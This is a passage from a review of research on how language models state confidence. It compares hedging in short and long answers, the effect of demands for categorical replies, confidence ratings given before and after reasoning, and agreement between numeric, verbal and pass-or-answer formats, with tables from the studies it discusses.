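Llama's rare hedging is enough to explain this high agreement. It hedged on 7.6% of facts asked alone and 0.7% of facts in paragraphs. If the two sets of hedges were unrelated, Llama would still be certain in both forms on 0.924 × 0.993 = 91.8% of facts, which is exactly the observed figure. It hedged in both forms on only 0.1%. Results from larger models were no more informative. Llama 3 70B hedged on 6.3% of facts asked alone and 0.2% of facts in paragraphs.

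Mismatches became common when Yang and colleagues trained the models to hedge. In the short-answer training, they asked a model each trivia question ten times and taught it to say it didn't know unless all ten answers were right. In the long-answer training, they rewrote the false claims in long answers as expressions of uncertainty. A third version mixed the two, with 70% long answers. The first four number columns below give their results as percentages of facts. The last two, calculated from those four, compare the actual agreement between forms with the agreement expected if hedging in one form were unrelated to hedging in the other.

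| Model and training | Hedged in both | Hedged only alone | Hedged only in paragraph | Certain in both | Agreement | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 0.1 | 7.5 | 0.6 | 91.8 | 92 | 92 |
| Llama, short answers | 40.1 | 29.1 | 3.4 | 27.4 | 68 | 48 |
| Llama, mixed | 54.6 | 13.4 | 7.4 | 24.6 | 79 | 54 |
| Llama, long answers | 23.5 | 48.3 | 1.8 | 26.4 | 50 | 39 |
| Mistral, none | 0.2 | 14.3 | 0.6 | 84.5 | 85 | 85 |
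| Mistral, short answers | 0.6 | 69.8 | 0.0 | 29.6 | 30 | 30 |
| Mistral, mixed | 20.7 | 38.3 | 7.6 | 33.4 | 54 | 46 |
| Mistral, long answers | 16.5 | 39.9 | 6.1 | 37.5 | 54 | 46 |

Training lowered the raw agreement between the two forms in every case. But in five of the six trained versions, agreement exceeded chance by more than before, so the two forms became more closely related. The exception is Mistral after short-answer training, which hedged on 70% of facts asked alone and on less than 1% in paragraphs. It apparently learned to say "I don't know" to short questions, but this didn't carry over to paragraphs.

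In every row, the more common mismatch is that the model hedges when asked about the fact alone but states it flatly in the paragraph. One sentence in the paper describes the opposite pattern, but the figure caption and the rest of the text support the reading given here.

The sizes of these effects are much less certain than their existence, because the paper's numbers are inconsistent. By a rough calculation from its main tables, untrained Llama hedged overall on about 2% of facts asked alone, well below 7.6%. By the same calculation, Mistral with mixed training hedged on about 21% of facts asked alone and 33% in paragraphs, which reverses the direction. The paper also gives two settings for random word choice. Under the higher one, a model might hedge on one try and not on the next, which would create mismatches even between two copies of the same question.

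### Commanding instructions and brevity

Instructions also strongly affect how much a model hedges, without changing what it knows. Yang and colleagues gave the untrained Llama 3 8B ten example answers that expressed uncertainty. The share of unknown facts on which it admitted ignorance rose from 2% to 86% in short answers, but only from 1% to 13% in paragraphs. The examples also made it disclaim facts it knew, and the share of these that it stated correctly in short answers fell from 89% to 23%.

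*Demands Are All You Need* (2026) tested the tone of the request. It put 50 factual questions and 50 questions of opinion to GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each in three versions. One version invited caveats and nuances, one added nothing, and one ended: "I need a straight answer. No maybes, no qualifiers, just tell me." GPT-4o-mini rated the hedging in each of the 900 replies from 0 (none) to 4 (uncertainty dominates). The average scores were:

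| Type of question | Caveats invited | Nothing added | Straight answer demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | 2.38 | 1.59 | 0.43 |
| Fact | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

On opinions, the demand removed most of the hedging, probably because of its content more than its tone, since "no maybes, no qualifiers" is an instruction not to hedge. In only one of the 900 replies did a model criticize its own answer for this. Claude answered that eating meat is unethical, then added that it had dropped its qualifiers on request and that doing so was misleading.

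The factual questions were very easy, such as who wrote *Hamlet*, and the replies had almost no hedging to remove, so the experiment can't show whether a commanding tone suppresses justified doubt about a hard question. But it does show that an invitation can produce hedges about facts that the models almost certainly get right. Asked for the boiling point of water at sea level, one model gave 100°C and added that the figure varies with atmospheric pressure. The scoring was fairly rough. A human rater gave exactly the same score in 67% of a sample of 100 replies and a score within one point in 92%. Each model also answered each version only once. Still, a drop from 1.59 to 0.43 is too large to be noise.

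There is less evidence about the effect of brevity. A model that can give only a year and a percentage cannot hedge in words, but it can express doubt through the percentage. Most of the models in UNCLE hedged more in short replies than in paragraphs when the short replies left room for a hedge. This may be because "I don't know" is a complete reply to a short question but interrupts a paragraph.

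*Not One Belief* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell over two turns of a conversation. Neither answer length nor the word "briefly" in the follow-up message explained the fall, and an average drop of 0.13 remained after adjusting for length. No other model family showed the drop reliably, and Phi-4's confidence rose. An auditor should therefore expect a model to drop its hedges when told to be categorical, but shouldn't assume that asking for a short answer will have the same effect.

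### When the answer changes too

UNCLE's comparison of hedges has a more basic problem, which is that the two answers being compared may differ. Suppose a model replies "1869, I think" to the short question and writes "the canal opened in 1867" in the paragraph. It hedged about one date and was certain about the other. The form of the question changed the answer, but not necessarily the confidence the model would report for either date.

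Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, measured how often something like this happens. They took 600 topics from Wikipedia, half from its most viewed pages and half from its least viewed, and chose five facts about each. Models answered five short questions per topic and, separately, one long question covering all five facts in order. For the Punic Wars, the facts were when the first war took place, how long the wars lasted, which powers fought, who the famous Carthaginian general was and what he crossed Italy with. The study tested 16 open Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each answer was correct. The study didn't ask the models how confident they were, so its results concern only correctness.

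For nearly every model, 73% to 78% of facts got the same verdict whether asked alone or included in a long answer. Most of the rest were judged right only when asked alone. Some of these differences are probably judging errors. Gemini, the judge, disagreed with a human on 8% of short answers and 5% of long ones. If those errors are independent, they would make the verdicts differ on about 12% of facts even if no answer changed. Allowing for this, correctness would have changed for roughly 13% to 19% of facts.

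The share of facts whose answer changed must be higher than that, because two different wrong answers count as agreement. In an illustration by Islam and colleagues, a model dates the First Punic War to 264–243 BCE in one reply and to 264–241 AD in the other, and both are wrong. Most models were right on only 30% to 50% of facts, so there could be many such cases.

Islam and colleagues also found that models were wrong in both forms more often than they were right in both, and they treat this as their most critical finding. It means only that the models' accuracy, averaged over the two forms, was below 50%, because the share right in both minus the share wrong in both always equals the sum of the two accuracies minus one. It doesn't show whether the forms agree.

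Accuracy in the long answers also fell steadily, from 51.3% for the facts requested first to 30.1% for those requested fifth. Islam and colleagues think that each additional requirement makes retrieval harder. That is plausible, but the AI system that wrote the questions may also have tended to put the easiest fact first. Shuffling the order would separate the two explanations. Islam and colleagues also found that correct answers come in runs, with accuracy rising to 57% after four correct facts and falling to 24% after three wrong ones. But a mixture of famous and obscure topics would produce runs even if no answer influenced the next.

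If position does lower accuracy, stated confidence should differ between the two forms. Suppose a model is right about certain facts 50% of the time when asked for them alone and 30% of the time when they come fifth in a paragraph. If its stated confidence is 50% in the short answer and 30% in the paragraph, it is calibrated in both. An auditor who saw only the two confidence figures might conclude that the model's confidence was unstable, when the difference correctly reflected its lower accuracy in the paragraph.

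Average confidence can also fall because the model's answers changed, even if its confidence in each answer it repeated did not. For example, a model might give the same answer about 80 of 100 facts in both forms, with 90% confidence each time. For the other 20, it might give one answer with 70% confidence when asked alone and a different answer with 40% confidence in the paragraph. Average confidence would then fall from 86% to 80%, entirely because of the 20 facts whose answers changed.

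Confidence doesn't always fall when accuracy does, though. *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) had models judge the claims in long texts and found that unsupported claims can become more common with no significant change in the models' self-assessments. In that case, the long form makes the model more overconfident.

Islam and colleagues also switched off components of four small Qwen models, one at a time, to see which ones each answer depended on. When a model got a fact right in both forms, its two answers depended on more similar components than when it got the fact right in only one (an overlap of 0.316 against 0.272). This fits the idea that a model can use different components to recall the same fact. But when only one answer is right, the two answers contain different words, and producing different words might by itself involve different components.

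### Holding the answer fixed

To test whether the form of a question changes confidence itself, an analyst has to compare confidence in the same answer. The simplest way is to ask for each fact both alone and within a long answer, keep the facts on which the two answers match, and compare the model's stated confidence. If the model adds a percentage after each claim in the long answer, the analyst doesn't have to convert hedges into numbers.

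This method's weakness is that the matching facts are mostly ones the model reliably gets right. If its stated confidence is 95% for all of them in both forms, the analyst learns little about facts the model gets right less often, where the form probably matters most.

Alternatively, the analyst could supply the answer, putting the sentence "The Suez Canal opened in 1869" into a short reply and into the middle of a long one, and let the model write only the percentage that comes next. This works for any fact, including those the model would get wrong, but in at least one of the two replies the model is rating words it might not have chosen. An experiment by Kim and Kang suggests that inserting the answer has little effect on confidence in itself. When they supplied a model's own short answer and had it write only the probability, its average confidence changed by at most 2.2 percentage points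 in any of their tests.

However, the fact has to be worded the same way in both settings. Kim and Kang also supplied correct answers to trivia questions under two accepted names, and average confidence was 11 points higher for the standard name than for the first listed alternative. If a paragraph says "the waterway was inaugurated in 1869" and a short answer says "1869", any difference in confidence could come from the wording.

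Nobody appears to have published this comparison between short and long answers. Kim and Kang's experiment is the closest in design, but it measured token probability when it changed the context, and they list long answers as still untested. *DECK* (2026), which classifies model errors by consistency and confidence, proposes as future work that each claim in a long answer be scored separately. It names two unsolved problems: matching claims across answers that phrase or order them differently, and assigning a confidence to a claim that can be worded in different ways.

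The best evidence on newer models covers only parts of the comparison. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on 99 trivia questions. The confidence the models stated with their short answers separated right answers from wrong ones very well, with an AUROC of 0.94 for Claude and 0.96 for DeepSeek. These figures are far above the average of 0.70 that Kim and Kang found in smaller models on other questions, but they are imprecise because Claude made only eight errors and DeepSeek nine.

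Meyer and colleagues then kept each answer fixed and asked for the confidence again in a separate request. DeepSeek's average confidence dropped to 78%, although 91% of its answers were right. The confidence it had given with the answers had an ECE of 0.029, so that average must have been within three points of its accuracy, or at least 88%. Asking afterwards therefore lowered DeepSeek's confidence by at least ten points, even though the answers were unchanged and no long text was involved.

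They also reworded the separate request, once as a paraphrase and once by asking for the probability that the answer was wrong, which they subtracted from 100%. Ratings moved by an average of 4 to 8 points from the original request, and for 4% to 9% of answers the rating crossed 80%. Some of the movement in Claude's ratings may be random, because the researchers couldn't switch off its random word choice. Either way, a five-point gap between a short reply and a paragraph would be no larger than the change that rewording a short request can produce.

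The same paper includes a small test of longer output. DeepSeek wrote five claims about each of 20 people and gave a confidence for each claim. Wikipedia supported or contradicted 88 of the 100 claims. Average confidence was 92% for the supported claims and still 83% for the contradicted ones, though there were only five of those. The test can't show whether DeepSeek would have been more or less confident about each fact alone, because Meyer and colleagues didn't ask for the same facts in short questions. The output was also a list of separate claims rather than connected prose.

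Checking the claims was also difficult. In the first round of labelling, Claude Sonnet 5 marked 20 claims as contradicted by Wikipedia, but the researchers checked these by hand and overturned 15. Such mistakes could easily hide a difference of a few points between forms. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* avoids this problem by using six computer-generated tasks that each have exactly one correct long answer, so a program can grade every part without a judge. An analyst could turn any part into a short question and compare a model's confidence in it alone and in the full answer. These tasks would be less informative about facts that a model has to recall from its training, such as the opening of the Suez Canal.

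## Confidence given at once and after reasoning

Discursive elicitation also covers cases where a model writes out its reasoning before it states its confidence. Suppose a user asks when the Suez Canal opened and a model replies "1869, 60%". If the user tells it to reason first, it might write down a detail about the opening ceremony, consider and reject 1867, and answer "1869, 85%". Many current models, known as reasoning models, reason first by default because their developers trained them to write a long chain of reasoning before each answer.

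The 25-point rise could be an update or a question-form effect, and the two percentages alone aren't enough to tell which. A model, like a person, should become more confident when it remembers something relevant, so the rise is an update if it comes from something in the reasoning that bears on whether 1869 is right. But if the model would have given 85% after any text that looked like reasoning, the rise is a question-form effect.

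### Four causes of a change

Reasoning can turn up evidence for or against an answer. It can also lead the model to a different answer, which then gets its own rating. A third possibility is that a page of argument makes any answer look well supported. Finally, the rating may follow the tone of the text, so that a model that has just written "maybe" three times gives a lower number. These causes predict different things:

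| Cause | Right answers | Wrong answers | If the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning finds evidence | Confidence rises | Confidence falls | The change remains |
| Reasoning changes the answer | Confidence fits the new answer | Confidence fits the new answer | The change disappears |
| An argument makes the answer look supported | Confidence rises | Confidence rises | The change remains, even after a bad argument |
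| The rating follows the tone | Falls with hedges, rises without | Falls with hedges, rises without | The change remains, even if only the wording differs |

If a model was calibrated before it reasoned and its answers stay the same, its average confidence should stay the same too, because the share of correct answers hasn't changed. Higher ratings for right answers should balance lower ratings for wrong ones. If the average over a large set of fixed answers goes from 60% to 85%, at least one of those averages is far from the actual share of correct answers.

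### Before and after the answer

A model's confidence ratings before and after reasoning can differ because they estimate different things. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, point out that the first estimates the chance that the model will solve the problem, while the second estimates the chance that its particular answer is right. If a model solves a problem in half of its attempts, its rating beforehand should be 50%. After an attempt, its rating should ideally be near 100% if the answer is right and near 0% if it is wrong.

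In one study, researchers trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters to rate their confidence at once and again after reasoning. On questions unlike the training data, the smaller model's second rating was on average 4.97 points higher than its first when the answer was right, and 3.61 points lower when it was wrong. This pattern fits the idea that reasoning finds evidence about whether the answer is right, but the effect is small, and the training rewarded the model for producing it.

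Finlay and colleagues also trained versions that gave only one rating. They trained two of these to predict the model's success rate over repeated attempts, one before thinking and the other after answering. On trivia questions, the 7-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.61 when it gave the rating before thinking and 0.84 when it gave it after answering. With 30 billion parameters, the figures were 0.50, which is no better than chance, and 0.87. Some of this gap is probably due to a training problem, because early ratings tended to collapse to a few values when the researchers trained them alongside other goals.

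Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, ran the comparison on models without such training. Each model first estimated its chance of answering correctly, then answered, then gave the probability that its answer was right. There were 1,800 questions of each type. The results for the two commercial models were:

| Model | Questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
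|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Facts | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | Maths | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Facts | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Maths | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

Rating the answer afterwards usually helped slightly. On factual questions, the gains in AUROC were 0.04, less than the variation between runs (about 0.05). The one large gain was Claude's on maths, where its early ratings were uninformative. This makes sense, since working through a maths problem reveals things that reading it doesn't, while recalling a date takes little working. The prompts also differed in more than timing, because Kale's first prompt told the model to think briefly about the number of steps and how it might fail, and the later one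 didn't.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) offers a possible reason why having an answer helps. It measured how much of the variation in a model's stated confidence a simple linear formula could recover from the model's internal state. The formula recovered about 75% just after the answer but only about 20% just before it. The model seems to assess how well the answer fits the question after writing the answer.

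The order of questions can also matter when no reasoning is involved. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude gave different probability estimates depending on which of several related probabilities they had to state first, although some of Claude's estimates did not shift significantly. An analyst who wants ratings from both before and after the reasoning should therefore collect them in separate conversations, because the first rating may influence the second.

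### Reasoning that improved calibration

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) makes the most thorough case for reasoning. It compares six reasoning models with ordinary chat models built on the same four base models, all with about 32 billion parameters, on six sets of 1,000 questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. Higher accuracy can't fully explain this advantage, because on one set of factual questions the reasoning version of GLM-4 was right less often than the ordinary version (57% against 64%) but had a better ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a better AUROC (0.72 against 0.64).

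The count of 33 probably includes a copying error, because the paper's tables give identical figures for two different models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, on all six sets. Leaving out one of the two gives 27 out of 30, which is about as high a proportion. But both kinds of model were told to reason step by step, so the experiment compares two styles of reasoning rather than reasoning with none.

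Yoon and colleagues tested the second comparison by stopping the reasoning at every tenth of its length and asking for an answer and a confidence rating. They used factual questions, on which accuracy changed little. The reasoning models' calibration mostly improved steadily as the reasoning went on, while the ordinary models' calibration showed no such improvement and sometimes got worse.

They also edited the reasoning of one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and had it rate its answers again. In one version, GPT-4.1 removed hedges such as "I think" and "maybe". In another, GPT-4.1 removed detours and second thoughts and kept only the steps that supported the final answer.

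| Reasoning the model saw | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Hedges removed | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Only supporting steps kept | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing the hedges made the model more confident without making its confidence a worse guide to which answers were right. On TriviaQA it then rated almost every answer at 95% or 65%, and the answers at 95% were generally right. So the tone of the text partly determines how confident the model is, but the information about which answers are right comes from something other than tone.

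When the reasoning included only the steps supporting the answer, the model was about as badly calibrated as with no reasoning at all, although it still separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better. Its accuracy barely changed, so different answers don't explain the poor calibration. Reasoning that argues only for one answer apparently inflates confidence, and including discarded alternatives and second thoughts limits this.

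The effect of particular phrases is less clear. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, searched the reasoning of seven models for phrases associated with high or low confidence, which they measured mainly by token probability. "Maybe" and "perhaps" appeared with higher confidence, and "let check" with lower. Telling the models to avoid the high-confidence phrases lowered expected calibration error (ECE) in six of the seven. But telling them to use those phrases also lowered ECE in five, so the extra instruction may matter more than the phrases.

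### Why studies of longer reasoning disagree

Other studies found that reasoning makes models overconfident, but several of them measured something other than stated confidence. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) found that token probability became a worse guide to correctness after reasoning in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The reasoning has nearly stated the answer before the model gives it, so the answer's words are highly predictable whether or not they are right. Sampling agreement remained reliable, and asking the model whether its answer was correct gave mixed results. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found that reasoning raised the probability of the chosen option, especially when that option was wrong. Neither result shows what percentage a model would give if asked for its confidence.

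In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash statements from UN climate reports and had it guess whether scientists had marked each one as low, medium, high or very high confidence. When allowed to reason for longer, it guessed higher labels. Each label is the model's estimate of the scientists' confidence, so the model could guess "very high" and still be unsure that its guess was right.

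Changes in accuracy explain more of the disagreement. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Going from low to high effort raised accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, by 10.8 points and lowered ECE by 5.5. If the models were overconfident throughout, ECE is roughly average confidence minus accuracy, so confidence must have risen by about 5 points, and calibration improved only because accuracy rose faster. On SimpleQA, which tests obscure facts, accuracy hardly rose and calibration got worse.

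Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that a model got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. Accuracy on these is zero, so ECE equals the average confidence, which rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. More reasoning made both models more confident in wrong answers, although they may have switched from one wrong answer to another on some questions.

The amount of reasoning may also matter less than its kind. When Yoon and colleagues made models reason for longer by adding "Wait" to the end of their reasoning, calibration didn't reliably improve. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that calibration was worst at a moderate length, when a model had reached an answer but hadn't yet rechecked it. More reasoning could therefore appear to harm calibration in a study that compares short with moderate lengths, and to improve it in one that compares moderate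 with long.

### Telling an update from a question-form effect

As with short and long answers, the basic control is to keep the answer fixed and have the model rate its confidence in that answer twice, once immediately and once after reasoning. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) has a suitable prompt for the immediate rating, which repeats the question and the model's previous answer and asks for one of ten labels without any reasoning or explanation.

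Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, measured how stated confidence changes when a model expresses doubt while reasoning. They stopped the reasoning of two 4-billion-parameter vision-language models just before an expression of doubt such as "wait", and again after the sentence containing it, keeping the final answer fixed. Confidence moved by at most 2 points in 78.5% of cases for Qwen3-VL-4B and in 49% for a version trained to be better calibrated. Neither model's confidence tended to fall, so in these small models the rating doesn't simply follow the tone of the text.

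The surrounding text has to stay the same in such tests. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), models gave the highest rating to significantly more problems in every altered context than in the baseline.

Replacing the reasoning with filler text, such as counting from 1 to 100, shows whether length alone changes the confidence rating. The filler should have as many tokens as the reasoning, and the analyst has to check that the model wrote filler rather than reasoning. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 wrote out reasoning in roughly 60% and 90% of replies, respectively, even when told to count. Writing the first words of the answer for the model prevented this.

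Even filler text unrelated to the question can improve a model's answers. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) cites a test in which 300 tokens of counting raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-step questions from 18% to 34%. If confidence rises after filler, the analyst should check whether it rises mainly for right answers, which would suggest hidden computation, or for all answers.

Having a model argue for wrong answers tests whether the quality of its reasoning affects its confidence. In a hypothetical example, a model rates a set of correct but obscure dates at 60% on average when asked for its confidence immediately. For the same dates, it gives 85% after reasoning and 62% after filler text of the same length. The model then writes an argument for each of a set of wrong dates that it had also rated at 60%, and its average confidence in them rises to 84%.

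Of the 25-point rise, 2 points come from writing any text, another 22 from writing an argument, and only 1 from the argument being for the right date. The rise depends mostly on whether the model writes an argument, rather than on the argument's quality, so it is a question-form effect. If confidence in the wrong dates had fallen to 40%, most of the rise for the correct dates would have been an update. The comparison requires equal starting points because 84% means something different for a date that the model first rated at 30%.

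If a model doesn't know the date, whether it is fair to fault it for believing a good argument depends on where the argument came from. If the model wrote the argument on instruction, it is hardly evidence, because the model could have written one for any date. If the analyst presents the argument as the model's own free reasoning, the model has some reason to trust it. Arguments with a flaw the model could detect, such as an arithmetic error, make a fairer test.

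Yang, Han and colleagues ran a test of this kind on ten sets of questions, comparing sound responses with versions that contained one error. Qwen3-VL-4B's confidence was on average only 5.9 points higher for the sound versions, even though some of the flawed ones had the error in the answer itself. Calibration training improved ECE from 0.432 to 0.116, but the difference afterwards was still only 5.3 points. Hiding the model's whole reasoning lowered its confidence by 4.3 points before this training and raised it by 1.2 points after. Unlike the model in the invented example, then, these models give ratings that hardly depend on the reasoning, good or bad, and the improved ECE did not reveal this.

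Other models' stated confidence does depend on their reasoning, though not always on its quality. *ReFIne* (2025), which presents a framework for more trustworthy reasoning models, replaced words and numbers in the reasoning with random ones and kept the answer. Confidence fell for right and wrong answers alike, so the model responded to the damaged text, but the drop didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

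In *The Civilization Framework* (2026), models with limited means of checking their answers were 45.5% confident on average and right 32.5% of the time. When they first received a wrong answer from elsewhere, their confidence rose to 69.2% and their accuracy was 34.0%. This result was exploratory, and the wrong answer came without an argument for it. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) used arguments, but measured whether models changed their answers rather than their confidence. Longer arguments persuaded the models more often, whether or not the reasoning was correct, but the models changed their answers less often when the original answer was right.

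### When to trust the later rating

If reasoning changes the answer, only the confidence rating given afterwards applies to the answer the user receives. That rating is also more trustworthy on problems that need working out, such as maths, where the steps can expose a mistake.

For simple recall of facts, the results from Yoon and colleagues support trusting the confidence rating a model gives after reasoning over the one it gives at once, if the model has considered alternatives and tried to rule them out. If it has only defended its first answer, its higher confidence is suspect. Asking it to look for flaws doesn't reliably fix this. When Mei and colleagues gave the reasoning to a fresh copy of the model and asked it to look for flaws, calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident.

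An analyst with an answer key can find out which rating is better for a given model by comparing both on the same fixed answers. If confidence rises from 60% to 70% on right answers and falls from 60% to 45% on wrong ones, the later rating is better. If it rises to about 85% on both, reasoning hasn't helped the model tell right answers from wrong ones, and the first rating is safer to report unless the model was underconfident to begin with.

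## Numbers, verbal labels, hedges and the choice to pass

A model can express doubt about an answer by writing "60%", choosing the label "somewhat unsure", putting "probably" before the answer, or declining to answer. The experiments with probabilities and ranges showed that people's calibration depends heavily on the kind of reply they give. If all of a model's replies come from one underlying estimate, the questions that get its least confident replies in one form should also get its least confident replies in the others, even if one form produces higher confidence overall. Researchers usually check this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two forms put the questions in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed.

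### One set of questions in three formats

Ghosh and colleagues ran the most direct test, on five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Each model received 500 questions from each of six sets: well-known facts, obscure facts, deliberately difficult facts, school arithmetic, and easier and harder competition maths. It expressed its confidence in three formats:

- a whole number from 0 to 100
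- one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea"
- a choice between answering and passing, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass

Before the experiment, the researchers decided to treat the formats as measures of the same thing only if every pair had a rank correlation of at least 0.60. The correlations were 0.126 between numbers and labels, 0.247 between labels and the choice to pass, and −0.069 between numbers and the choice to pass. The numbers barely correlated with either of the other formats, and higher numbers went with slightly more passing.

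The scoring rule shows when a pass contradicts a stated confidence. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 points on average. Passing earns nothing, so answering is better only if p is more than two thirds. A model that is 90% sure would earn 0.7 points on average by answering, so it should answer. But the models passed on 26.8% of the questions they had rated at 90 or higher. They gave such ratings 13,121 times out of 15,000, so there were about 3,500 contradictions.

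The models' passes probably reflected their accuracy better than their numerical confidence did. On the 842 questions the researchers used to compare confidence signals, the models were right only 28% of the time. Answering them all would have lost 1.16 points per question, so the models should have passed far more often than they did. This doesn't show that they passed on the right questions, because passing at random would also have saved points. A model with half a billion parameters may not be able to work out the break-even point, and may just react to the mention of a penalty.

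The clustering of ratings at the top of the scale also limits how high the correlations can be. Suppose we only distinguish ratings below 90, which make up 12.5% of the total, from the rest, and that the models pass on 27% of all questions. Even if the models passed on every question rated below 90, the correlation would be only 0.62, barely above the required 0.60. The real limit is somewhat different because ratings also vary between 90 and 100. This limit can explain a weak positive correlation, but not a negative one. The negative correlation could come from combining different models, if those that give the highest ratings also pass the most.

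Ghosh and colleagues predicted that sampling agreement would be the best calibrated signal and stated confidence the worst. On all the test questions for which they had data, the signals' expected calibration errors (ECEs) were between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to separate. On the 842 matched questions, the labels had a lower ECE than sampling agreement but only half the resolution. This is because the recalibrated labels stayed close to the overall accuracy of 28%. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, they never went above 50%.

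Recalibration can also make signals appear to agree. The correlation between stated confidence and a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state, was 0.086 for the raw scores and 0.83 after recalibration. Most of this increase came from adjusting each combination of model and question set separately, which gives both signals low scores on hard sets and high scores on easy ones. The increase is therefore little evidence that the signals agree on individual questions.

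### Rewording a request for a number

Changing only the wording of a request has much less effect. In experiments added to *Look It Up* in August 2026, Kale (2025) put 100 factual questions to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using two prompts that both asked for confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. One was worded as an instruction to rate confidence in the answer, the other as an instruction to accompany the answer with a confidence score. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.85 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude, or 0.84 and 0.86 when the models could search the web. These are ordinary correlations rather than rank correlations, but they are clearly far higher than any in the three-format study. Still, at a correlation of 0.85, one set of scores accounts for only 72% (0.85²) of the variation in the other, even though the change of wording was trivial.

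Xia and colleagues also found that wording had little effect in 11 models, including GPT-4o. They used ten versions of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". Their robustness score is one minus the average standard deviation of a model's confidence across the versions that led to the same answer. Stated confidence scored 0.99 on science questions and 0.98 on PopQA, a set of questions about facts that range from well known to obscure, so ratings typically moved by one or two percentage points.

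But a model that gives 95% confidence every time gets a perfect robustness score, so Xia and colleagues also measured sensitivity. This is how much more the ratings differ between answers with different meanings than between rewordings of the same answer. Stated confidence scored 0.03 on the science questions and 0.07 on PopQA, so switching to a different answer changed the rating by only 3 to 7 points more than rewording the same answer did. P(True) was a little less robust (0.95 and 0.93) but much more sensitive (0.18 and 0.25).

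Ratings can be highly robust in this sense and still have the near-zero correlations that Ghosh and colleagues found. A model that picked either 95 or 100 at random whenever someone asked for its confidence would have ratings with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and so a robustness of 0.975. But its ratings under two wordings would have a correlation of zero, and they would contain no information about which answers are more likely to be right.

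This doesn't explain Kale's results, which are correlations. Three differences between the experiments might:

- Kale changed a few words, while Ghosh and colleagues changed the kind of reply.
- GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are far more capable than small Qwen2.5 models.
- The Qwen2.5 ratings were nearly all at the top of the scale.

Some evidence supports the ceiling explanation. Without web search, GPT-5 was right on 75.5% of Kale's full question set and had an ECE of 0.10. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so GPT-5's average was at most about 86%. By the same reasoning, Claude's was at most about 81%. Both models must have given many ratings well below 90, which leaves room for a high correlation. However, Kale reports that web search raised the models' confidence, yet the correlations barely fell.

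Small models can also keep their general level of confidence when the wording changes. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, asked five models with 3 to 7 billion parameters to state their confidence as a decimal between 0 and 1, and then as a percentage in a differently phrased question. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question, the models were right 16% to 29% of the time, and their average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 60 to 78 points. All five were still overconfident when asked for a percentage, and the change was below ten points for four of them. These are averages, so a model could have given its low ratings to different questions each time.

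Karmakar and Chatterjee also found that rewording a prompt can stop a model from giving a usable number. After one paraphrase of a task about the tone of film reviews, only 0.2% of Mistral 7B's replies to the follow-up request contained a confidence figure that a program could read. For most of the other prompts and tasks, more than 80% of replies did. Dropping unreadable replies from a study would hide this problem, and the average would cover only the questions for which the model gave a readable figure.

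None of these studies tests the same model with both a new wording and a new kind of reply, so they can't separate the three explanations. Comparisons of percentages with hedges in larger models, described below, come closer to doing so.

### The numeric scale

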